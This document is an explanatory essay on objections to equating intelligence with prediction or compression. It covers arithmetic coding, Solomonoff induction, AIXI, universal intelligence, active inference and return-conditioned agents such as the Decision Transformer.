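# Objections to Identifying Intelligence with Prediction and Compression

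## What is claimed when intelligence is identified with prediction or compression?

Data compression means re-encoding a file in fewer bits. It is lossless when a program can restore the original exactly. Prediction here means assigning probabilities to whatever comes next in a sequence, such as the next letter of a text or the next pixel of an image. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that the two tasks are closely connected. Good probabilities for a source of data yield short codes for it, and no code can be shorter on average than a limit set by the source's own probabilities. Some computer scientists have since made the much stronger claim that intelligence is the ability to compress or predict well, or that this ability is at least its core. The idea gained a wide following once language models, which engineers first train only to predict text, began to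 answer exam questions and write computer code.

Part of this thesis is a theorem, and the rest is easier to judge with the theorem in hand.

### From predictor to compressor and back

Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities to the possible symbols before each symbol in a three-symbol message, and the symbols that occur had been given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Encoding a symbol takes log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it, so the message has a code length of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A better predictor that gave each of these symbols a probability of 1/2 would reduce the code length to 3 bits.

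Arithmetic coding produces a file whose length is close to the sum. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, divides that piece according to the next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the message ends. In the example, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64. The file is a number inside the final piece, written in binary. Since 1/64 is 2^−6, about six binary digits are enough to identify that piece. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions, and at each step reads off the symbol whose piece contains the number. Rounding adds at most two bits in total, however long the message is.

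The average code length per symbol is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which engineers minimise when they pretrain a language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that this training is therefore literally a search for better compression.

Any compressor can also be used to predict the next symbol in a text. One compresses the text so far, with gzip for example, then compresses it again with a candidate symbol added. If the output grows by n bits, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 2^-n, so one extra bit means 1/2 and three extra bits mean 1/8.

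This recipe works rather badly in practice. When Delétang and colleagues used it to complete half-finished images, gzip produced much noisier pictures than a language model did. Gzip stores repeated strings as units, so a likely continuation several bytes long can add little to the compressed file as a whole, but the recipe misses it because it tries one byte at a time. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, identify a more basic fault. Compressed files grow by whole bits, so the recipe can only weight outcomes by powers of two. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a compressor that uses one bit for either side implies even odds, and the resulting predictor loses about 0.03 bits on every toss, however long the sequence.

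They repair this by considering only compressors that preserve order, meaning that the codes sort in the same order as the messages. They prove that a good predictor can be quickly converted into a good compressor of this kind, and vice versa, with a gap of at most two bits on the whole message. Arithmetic coding preserves order, but many other compressors don't, and for those the equivalence can fail. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If they do exist, then for some sources a fast compressor reaches Shannon's limit while every fast predictor does badly.

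The most secure part of the thesis is that prediction and compression are the same thing, but even this holds only if the compressor preserves order or computing time is ignored. Suppose a source picks a short random key, prints a long string of pseudo-random digits computed from the key, and then prints the key. A compressor that works on the whole message can find the key at the end and need only store that. A predictor works from left to right, and no fast method can distinguish the digits from noise, so the key arrives too late to help.

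### The ideal compressor and its practical substitutes

Marcus Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind, funds the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia. In the prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, he uses the first thousand decimals of π, which begin 14159 and end 01989, to illustrate how far compression could go. The digits look random to anyone who does not recognise them, and such a reader has no way to shorten them or guess the next one. A reader who recognises them can replace them with a short program that computes π, and can keep running it to get digit 1,001.

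Kolmogorov complexity pushes the idea to its limit. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, with no limit on running time. Solomonoff induction is the predictor to match. Rather than bet everything on the shortest program, it mixes the predictions of all programs consistent with the data and gives each a weight of 2^−length, so that a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Write S(x) for the probability the mixture gives to data x, and q(x) for the probability that some particular program q, of length ℓ(q), gives to it. Then

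−log2 S(x) ≤ −log2 q(x) + ℓ(q).

Encoding the data with the mixture takes at most ℓ(q) more bits than encoding it with q, however long the data is. Over a long enough stretch, the mixture therefore predicts about as well as the best program, and nobody has to know beforehand which program that is.

Nobody can compute either ideal. Matt Mahoney (2006) proves this for Kolmogorov complexity in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could run through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. But that second program would itself be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string's complexity would also have to be below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Mahoney also gives a more concrete example, a billion zero bytes encrypted with a standard cipher under the key "foobar". A very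 short program can generate the result, but to anyone without the key it is incompressible noise.

Practical methods are limited to computable criteria. Minimum description length (MDL) picks the model M that minimises L(M) + log2(1/P(X|M)), where the first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the second is the number needed to describe the data X given the model. Useful models lie between two extremes that Hutter describes. A model that contains the whole file needs no further bits for the data, but it is as long as the file. A model that treats every possible file as equally likely takes almost no space, but it does not make the data any shorter to encode.

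For a neural network with billions of trained weights, though, L(M) is enormous. Sequential code length avoids this problem. The learner predicts each item, adds the code length of that prediction to the total, and then trains on the item before moving to the next. Since the decoder can repeat the same training, the archive has to include only the learning program and not the weights. Storing old items helps only if it improves predictions of new ones, and slow learning lengthens the code because the poor early predictions stay in the total.

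How we interpret the best-known experiment in this area depends on the choice of accounting. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model trained mostly on text, with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech. The figures below give compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
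|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia, weights not counted | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B, weights not counted | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, weights counted | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which do not match its results table. A text model compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC, even though it worked in chunks of only 2,048 bytes and the older programs in these rows could use much longer stretches. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, instead more than doubled the size of the images.

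The weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so counting them makes the "compressed" gigabyte about 140 times its original size. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models of this kind save space overall only on terabytes of data. Counting the weights is clearly fair if the aim is the shortest description of one particular gigabyte. If the aim is to find out how well a system predicts fresh data, the added size mostly reflects how small the test file was. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* similarly complains that counting model size is an elegant way to prevent memorisation but excludes the scale at which modern AI improves. Methods built on language-model architectures now beat older compressors on text. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 0.85 bits per byte on Wikipedia for such methods, against 2.58 for gzip.

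### From compression to intelligence

Mahoney connects prediction and compression to intelligence through the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose a machine had the ideal model of human text, so that for any string s it could compute P(s), the probability that people would produce s. A conversation is also a string, so given a question q, the machine could compute the probability of any answer a as P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q) and reply by drawing an answer from that distribution. Its answers would then follow the same distribution as a human's, and the judge could not use them to tell the two apart. Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one model P, and that the judge applies the same P when deciding whether an answer looks odd. He thinks that relaxing either assumption only makes things easier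 for the machine. If people differ, the judge has to attribute some odd answers to individual variation, and if the judge fails to notice answers that no human would give, those mistakes don't count against the machine.

One might object that people are intelligent but bad at compressing text. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part, which is recognising that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". But compression also requires the encoder and decoder to use exactly the same probabilities. Brains are too noisy for that, while computers do it easily.

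The argument seems sound, but it covers only the ideal case. It doesn't show how well a machine that falls slightly short of P would perform. Its standard is also human conversation, so a machine that reproduced P would reproduce human errors too. Mahoney wrote that it was not known whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

Hutter treats compression ratios as measures of intelligence that do not need a judge. He reasons that the more a reader understands, the more of a text one can delete without loss, because the reader can restore what is missing. If someone deletes a dozen words from an encyclopedia article on markup languages, a reader can restore a few by matching patterns and several more by knowing English, but restoring the others requires some knowledge of the subject.

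Hutter, the thesis's most prominent defender, identifies compression with understanding but treats it as one of two ingredients of intelligence. The same FAQ describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names compression and utility maximisation as the two key concepts for a formal definition. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Marcus Hutter*), Hutter said he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction, but added that prediction is not all we want, because we also want to act. His ideal agent, AIXI, accordingly combines Solomonoff-style prediction with planning.

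### Five claims

At least five different claims go under the slogan that compression is intelligence, and an argument against one may leave the others standing.

The strongest claim is that compression and intelligence are the same thing, with nothing further to explain. It is stated most plainly about understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression" and Zhang and Liu's 2025 claim that "to understand is to compress", but rejects the identity and treats compression as a by-product of understanding. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records, by copying them out in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets. A defender of the identity can answer that shorthand is poor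 compression, since it shortens every new observation by the same modest fraction, while Kepler's laws predict most of it. That answer has some force, but it changes the claim from one about compression as such to one about very good compression.

A weaker claim is that compressing well enough is sufficient for intelligence, whatever else intelligence involves. Mahoney argues for this in the case of text, and Hutter's FAQ states outright that lossless compression "implies AI". Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of modern language models, holds a version of it for next-word prediction. A looser claim, that effective compression can give rise to intelligence, is now common. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, calls it a prevailing view. A single superb compressor that was plainly not intelligent would refute the strict claim but not the looser one, which is part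 of the looser claim's appeal and also a weakness.

Others defend necessity, the claim that there is no intelligence without compression. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that a system that maintains itself in an uncertain world by regulating itself has to anticipate what will happen, and that it has to compress its history because it has too little memory and energy to keep all of it. They claim only that selection "strongly favors" such systems, and they exclude anything that persists by replicating fast or by being chemically stable. They also grant that compression can produce "compact fictions", regularities that save bits locally but fail elsewhere. Necessity is compatible with the view that intelligence also requires goals, action and much else.

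The claim that compression is a measure of intelligence requires only a reliable correlation, and there is evidence of one. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It found a correlation of −0.93 between average score and the number of bits per character (negative because fewer bits went with higher scores), which is strong for models of such different design. But the study covered only base models, which are trained only to predict text, and only fairly short passages. It also left three models out of the mathematics fit because they had probably trained on benchmark material. The correlation was considerably weaker when the text did not suit the task, as when mathematics scores were compared with compression of general web pages. Using compression as a measure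 therefore requires choosing a text, and that choice reflects a view about which abilities count.

Researchers have since built on the measure. *Information Capacity* (2025) scores language models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) extend code length from models alone to systems with tools, search and feedback. They count the bits such a system still needs to reconstruct a target. In chess, for example, a component that rules out illegal moves lowers the count.

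The last claim is that compression is a way to build intelligent machines. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* presents better compressors "as a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), inspired by the prize, describes a puzzle solver that works by compressing. This is a claim about engineering, and the success of language models counts heavily in its favour. One can accept it without taking a view on what intelligence is, since training for prediction might produce intelligence as a by-product, and might work only in combination with other kinds of training.

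The identity claim entails that prediction or compression is both sufficient and necessary for intelligence, and would make ideal compression a perfect measure of it. None of these weaker claims entails identity, so the objections are of several kinds. Some critics hold that prediction leaves out goals and action, since making a forecast does not involve choosing an action. Others object that the ideal theory ignores computing time. Others, including the AI researcher François Chollet, argue that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, not in how short a description it finds. Still others doubt that a strong predictor must have understanding, knowledge of causes, or goals of its own.

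## Does knowing what will happen settle what to do?

Hutter's own argument for compression includes a step between predicting well and acting well. The Hutter Prize FAQ argues that better compression gives better prediction, and that predicting an environment well is key to acting well in it. The theorem about codes and probabilities links compression to prediction. Sequential decision theory, the mathematics of making a series of choices under uncertainty, then turns a predictive model into the best possible actions. Prediction can be key to acting well without being enough for it. Decision theory is a separate theory, and the dispute is over how much of intelligence decision theory accounts for.

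### The AIXI equation

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, shows exactly where prediction ends. His exposition in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* starts from an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. He then replaces those probabilities with Solomonoff's mixture, extended so that each program also receives the agent's actions as input. At every step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a number r_t, the reward. It chooses its action by this rule:

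a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × S(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)

The predictor is the last factor, S. It is the weight that the mixture gives to a whole series of percepts if the agent takes a given series of actions:

S(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

The sum is over all programs q that output those percepts when given those actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The programs run on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.

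The terms to the left of S are for planning, not prediction. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the horizon, step m. The agent controls its actions but not its percepts, so each max picks the best action and each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive. The two alternate because the agent sees e_t before it chooses a_{t+1}, so its plan can depend on what happens. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter compared this to the standard way of analysing chess. A chess player assumes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply, whereas AIXI averages over what might happen.

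One could object that S predicts rewards too, since they arrive as part of each percept. It does, but a forecast that one action will bring a reward of 0.9 and another 0.1 gives no reason to prefer the first. That preference comes from the max. The horizon has to come from somewhere as well, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, lists it as an assumption alongside a computable world and Solomonoff's prior. (AIXI is also uncomputable, which is a separate objection.)

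### One predictor, opposite actions

Suppose two ships carry the same perfect weather model, which gives an 80% chance of a storm if a ship sails north today and a 10% chance if it sails south. The first ship carries tourists, and its autopilot gets a reward of 1 for a calm day and 0 for a stormy one. The expected reward is 0.2 for going north and 0.9 for going south, so the ship goes south. The second ship carries storm researchers, and its autopilot's rewards are reversed. The expected reward is 0.8 for going north and 0.1 for going south, so the ship goes north. The two models would encode the same weather records in the same number of bits, so nobody could tell from the code lengths which way each ship would sail.

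Agents can choose different actions even when they agree about rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a playground slide where an agent can either rest at the bottom or climb. Resting in cycle k earns 2^−(k+4). Climbing in cycle k earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns 2^−(k+1). Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent with a horizon of one cycle rests and an agent with a horizon of two climbs, though both know how the slide works.

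The same paper turns Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is a computable environment, which includes a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the measure gives simpler environments more weight. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it does well in only one environment, and that environment is rather complex. It scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and acts at random a tenth of the time. AIXI has the highest possible score.

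Compression enters this formula only as the weight on each environment. The agent contributes the reward it earns, which may not reflect how well it predicts. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with a very rich structure in which the reward is always at its maximum. Predicting its next observation might be extremely hard, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that an agent can use the same mixture as AIXI and plan in the same way, but minimise reward. This agent has the lowest possible universal intelligence. A defender of compression might say that it is as clever as AIXI and only has a different goal. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that reward earned is the whole of intelligence. But the two agents share a planner as well as a predictor, so their equal cleverness is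 no evidence that prediction alone would be enough.

### Guarantees for predictors that agents lack

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, as the length of a text depends on the language. This hardly matters for prediction, because a program written for one machine can run on another with an emulator in front of it. Changing machines therefore lengthens every program by at most the length of the emulator. A predictor with an awkward reference machine loses a fixed number of bits, and after that it predicts about as well as one with a better machine.

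Hutter conjectured that AIXI would also catch up, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible performance would shrink to zero in any computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this and extended the result to any agent of this kind with a fixed prior, meaning fixed starting weights for its hypotheses. He attributed the difficulty to the agent being active, while in sequence prediction it is only passive. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

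Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent with two actions, up and down. In one world, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives nothing. In a second world, the same is true until the agent chooses down enough times in a row, after which every down gives a reward of 1. An agent that has settled on up receives the same observations and rewards in both worlds, and can predict them perfectly. Yet in the second world its policy is worth at most 1/2, when at least 3/4 was available. It could find out which world it is in by choosing down for long stretches, but if it kept doing that it would never perform optimally in the first world. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no policy can become optimal in every computable environment, given a computable rule for discounting future rewards. Their proof covers policies that pick one definite action in each situation. *Strong Asymptotic Optimality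 in General Environments* later described an agent that succeeds, if its horizon is bounded, by exploring with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

A passive predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can learn from every mistake. An agent sees only the result of the action it took, not what the alternatives would have led to. AIXI does learn to predict the value of its own actions, as Leike and Hutter note, but in general not the value of those it never tries. An agent's mistakes can also have permanent consequences, whereas a wrong forecast doesn't change the sequence being predicted. In the podcast interview, Hutter gives the example of a driver whose single second of inattention ruins the rest of their life. He added that there are strong results about how much a predictor loses with a finite amount of data, while many results for AIXI cover only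 what happens eventually.

Leike and Hutter show that a universal mixture can make an agent stick to any computable policy, such as doing nothing, provided the agent expects enough reward from it. Suppose a world H behaves just as the ordinary mixture S predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Combining the two gives a new mixture, S′ = 0.5 × H + 0.005 × S, which is also a legitimate universal mixture and corresponds to a different reference machine. While the agent follows the policy, H and S predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift the balance between them from 100 to 1 in favour of H. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, and the agent does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

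Along the obedient path, S′ gives every history 0.505 times the probability that S gives it, which adds only 0.99 bits to the code length of the entire history, however long. The two mixtures are practically identical as compressors, but S′ can keep an agent idle forever.

Even an agent rewarded only for predicting bits correctly can fall into this trap. If AIXI expects future punishment for abandoning a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, it will keep to that policy and score 1/3, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though its mixture learns to predict the bits it sees. With a horizon of a single step, future punishment doesn't affect AIXI's choices, and it predicts properly.

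Some versions of AIXI therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. If the measure uses a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that each machine can emulate the other with a short program doesn't obviously help, since the bad machine in the example above needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. A more promising repair is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true.

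Exploration can also be dangerous, because it can lead an agent into a bad state it can't escape. Lattimore and Hutter admit that the usual definitions still count such an agent as optimal in the long run, because no action available to it there is better than any other. So AIXI's caution is not necessarily irrational. An agent that expects to be punished for deviating from a policy is right, given its prior, not to deviate. This is a problem for identifying intelligence with prediction, because the prior can determine everything the agent does while making almost no difference to how well it predicts the data it sees.

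### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards for their actions), makes a less technical version of the complaint about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, or piece of text. Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because a system that only predicts incoming tokens does not affect them or anything else in the world. He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is nothing for a model's supposed knowledge to be right about.

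Sutton is right about how base models learn. The training text is fixed, and the model's predictions don't change it. But when a model writes, each word it produces becomes part of the text it continues, so the same probabilities serve as a policy. Training has fitted that policy to what people wrote, whether or not their words achieved anything.

The definition Sutton borrows from McCarthy is more doubtful, since it implies that a system that could answer any factual question but pursued nothing would have no intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* more carefully allows that an agent might be intelligent in the abstract without having any objective, but adds that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That seems wrong for a forecaster, since anyone can compare its forecasts with events and act on them. Sutton's argument shows that a predictor needs something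 more to be an agent, but not that it lacks intelligence, unless one already accepts that only agents are intelligent.

Patel mainly answered that engineers can add goals afterwards. Models with further training on rewards had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought that they must have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he held that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience, and that imitating people is the wrong place to start. By this point they were arguing about engineering, and neither claimed that prediction had supplied the goal. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with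 the view that a system without goals has no intelligence.

### Is planning mere computation?

A defender of the thesis can concede that AIXI's equation has other parts and still argue that prediction is the only difficult one. On this view, once an agent knows what each action would lead to, it can choose an action by calculation.

This view has some merit. Hutter says in the podcast interview that an agent with no idea what its actions do cannot tell which of them are good. He and his colleagues built an approximation to AIXI that replaced Solomonoff's mixture with an ordinary data compressor and the full planning calculation with random sampling of possible futures. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being told the rules. This is good evidence that a compressor can serve as the learning part of an agent, though this agent also needed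 a planner and a reward signal.

In chess, almost all the difficulty lies in choosing a move, not in predicting what it will do. A short program can predict exactly how any legal move changes the board, and the standard analysis doesn't need to forecast the opponent's habits because it assumes the best reply. The player still has to search for a good move, and with 30 options at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means considering about 590 trillion lines of play. Hutter himself describes exact planning as computable but intractable. One can dismiss this search as mere computation only by treating computing time as irrelevant, but then finding the shortest program that generates a set of data would also be just a matter of brute-force search. So computing time has to count for planning if it counts for prediction.

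No amount of computation can supply the reward either. Hutter mentions an elevator whose designers penalise it for the time people spend waiting at the doors. It learns to pick everyone up and never let them out. If the designers add the time spent inside to the penalty, it stops serving the top floor, because the trip isn't worth it on average. Better forecasts would only help the elevator minimise the wrong penalty.

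Perhaps the reward could come from prediction itself. Hutter describes a version of AIXI, due to Orseau, that earns reward in proportion to how much it learns about the world, so nobody needs to set it tasks. An early version would have watched white noise on a television forever, because the noise always offered something new, but a later one can cope with randomness. Such an agent looks for things it cannot yet predict, but one could equally well build an agent that looks for things it can already predict. A well-known theory of the brain seems at first sight to describe the second kind.

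### Can action be a way of predicting better?

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce surprise. The surprise of an observation is its code length under the agent's model. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), an agent reduces surprise in perception by changing its model to fit the world, and in action by changing the world to fit its model. If this is right, action needs no principle beyond reducing surprise, and someone who lights a fire because they are cold is making their sensations match a prediction of warmth.

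*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes the standard objection, known as the dark room. An agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there, because every observation in it would be predictable. It would never look for places that were more surprising but better for its survival.

Defenders answer that a real animal's model includes expectations about the animal itself. The animal expects to be fed and warm, so starving in the dark would be very surprising to it. *Scaling active inference* (2019) states explicitly that the model encodes an agent's goals and desires as "prior preferences" for certain observations. It also splits the agent's objective into two parts: how well expected observations fit these preferences, and how much information the agent expects to gain. The second part gives the agent a reason to explore.

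This gets the agent out of the room by putting the goal into the model. Suppose the tourist ship "expects" calm weather with a probability of 0.9. Leaving aside the value of information, its average surprise is 0.47 bits if it sails south and 2.69 bits if it sails north, so it sails south. The research ship "expects" a storm with a probability of 0.9, which gives 0.79 bits for north and 3.00 for south, so it sails north. These are the same decisions as before, and one can rewrite any reward this way by making an outcome twice as probable for each extra unit of reward. But the 0.9 represents a preference rather than a forecast, and both ships still need the true forecast to work out their average surprise. If the research ship used its preferred probabilities to encode southern weather, it would use 3.00 bits a day, compared with 0.47 if it used the true forecast.

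A stronger defence comes from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, in which an agent's preferences correspond to the range of states it returns to after a disturbance. For an animal that regulates its temperature, "I will be at about 37 degrees" is then an accurate prediction as well as a goal. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, similarly describes agents that predict how they will behave and then verify the prediction by behaving that way. This may describe living things well, since animals that didn't return to survivable states left no descendants.

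Accurate prediction still doesn't determine the goal. A ship that predicts it will sail north, and does, is as accurate about itself as one that predicts it will sail south, and does. Natural selection has already determined which self-fulfilling predictions animals make. A machine that forecasts its own actions, such as Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, needs some other rule to choose among such predictions.

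## Can a predictor be turned into an agent by asking what a successful agent would do?

A predictor trained on records of agents at work learns to predict both their actions and what happens to them. One could therefore condition the predictor on the agent succeeding, use it to predict the agent's next action, and take that action. Nobody would have to write a planner, and reward would be one more item in the data. If this worked in general, acting well would be a special case of predicting well.

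The more traditional method uses the predictor only to forecast the consequences of each available action, and a search then selects the action. The two methods can use the same probabilities and still lead to opposite actions.

### Conditioning on success and searching for it

Suppose the records consist of games, each with a series of states s, actions a and a total reward g, called the return. Conditioning restricts a predictor's probabilities to the cases in which some statement holds, here that the return equals a high target G. The agent draws its action from

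P(a | s, G) = P(a | s) × P(G | s, a) / P(G | s).

The right-hand side starts from how often past agents chose each action, and gives more weight to actions that were more often followed by G. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, trace the idea to upside-down reinforcement learning, a 2019 proposal to map desired rewards directly to actions instead of predicting rewards.

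The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on sequences that alternate between the total reward still to come, the state and the action. An engineer sets a target for the total reward, and the network predicts an action. The program carries out the action, subtracts any reward received from the target, and runs the network again. On Atari games, simulated robots and a memory task, the system matched or beat the leading methods that learn from fixed records without a model of the environment. The target can also be a state to reach, a variant that *RvS* (2021) puts in the same framework.

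Searching uses the probabilities the other way round:

a = argmax_a Σ_g g × P(g | s, a).

The predictor estimates which returns would follow each candidate action, and the agent takes the action with the highest average return. Chess networks trained on an engine's evaluations of moves can choose moves this way. The return also depends on what the agent does later, so a one-step search has to assume how the agent will act after that step. A deeper search can compare whole plans, but it needs a world model that predicts each next state and reward. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes a working approximation to AIXI, built by Hutter and his colleagues, that plans this way. The Trajectory Transformer, published in 2021 like the Decision Transformer, learns to predict trajectories and then uses its predictions to plan. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes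 this as planning by generating sequences.

### When success was luck

Suppose action A pays 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing, action B always pays 5, and past agents chose each equally often. Then

P(A | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

An agent that asks for a return of 10 always chooses A and earns 1 on average. A search that compares average returns chooses B, which earns 5 on average. The predictor has made no error, and more data would not change its prediction, because everyone in the records who won 10 had chosen A.

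Asking for 5 would solve this example, but someone has to know that 5 is the best return the agent can count on, and working that out is a large part of planning. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), engineers generally set the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return. That is harmless when luck plays no part, but here it would tend to make the agent choose the gamble.

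Sometimes no target return makes the agent reliably choose the best action. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here, a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad action wins 10% of the time, but past agents chose the good action only 10% of the time and the bad one otherwise. A win returns 1 and a loss returns 0. The two actions are equally common among the recorded wins, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. An agent that targets a win therefore picks each action half the time and wins half its games, when it could win 90% by always choosing the good action.

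Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a conditioned predictor can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that the agent succeeded gives no extra information about how the environment responded to its actions. A return of 10 fails this test, because A always pays in games with that return but pays only one time in ten overall.

Their repair, called ESPER, changes the label on each game. One network sorts the recorded games into groups, and training penalises it whenever knowing a game's group helps a second network predict the environment's next state, so the groups reflect what the agents did and not how lucky they were. ESPER then computes the average return in each group and trains the predictor to condition on that average. In the first example the groups would be the A games, with an average of 1, and the B games, with an average of 5, so an agent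 conditioned on the highest average chooses B.

Paster and colleagues compared three methods on tasks that involve chance. The best possible average score on each is 1.

| Task | Conditioning on return (Decision Transformer) | Estimating the value of each action (CQL) | Conditioning on average return (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
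| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conditioning can evidently work very well with the right label, but that label is an expected return, the same average that the search formula takes over g. ESPER computes this average before the predictor learns to act, whereas a search computes it when the agent has to choose.

### What the records must contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a guarantee for conditioning on return. Let α be the share of games in the records that achieved the target, ε the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, and H the number of steps in a game. If each step earns between 0 and 1, and the agent lowers its target by each reward it receives, its average return falls short of the target by at most

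ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

In a fully predictable environment ε is zero, so the agent achieves the target return, provided that at least one recorded game reached it. The guarantee weakens quickly with a little randomness. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a surprise and 10% of recorded games reached the target. Over 10 steps, the shortfall could be as large as 1.2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the bound exceeds the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to constant factors.

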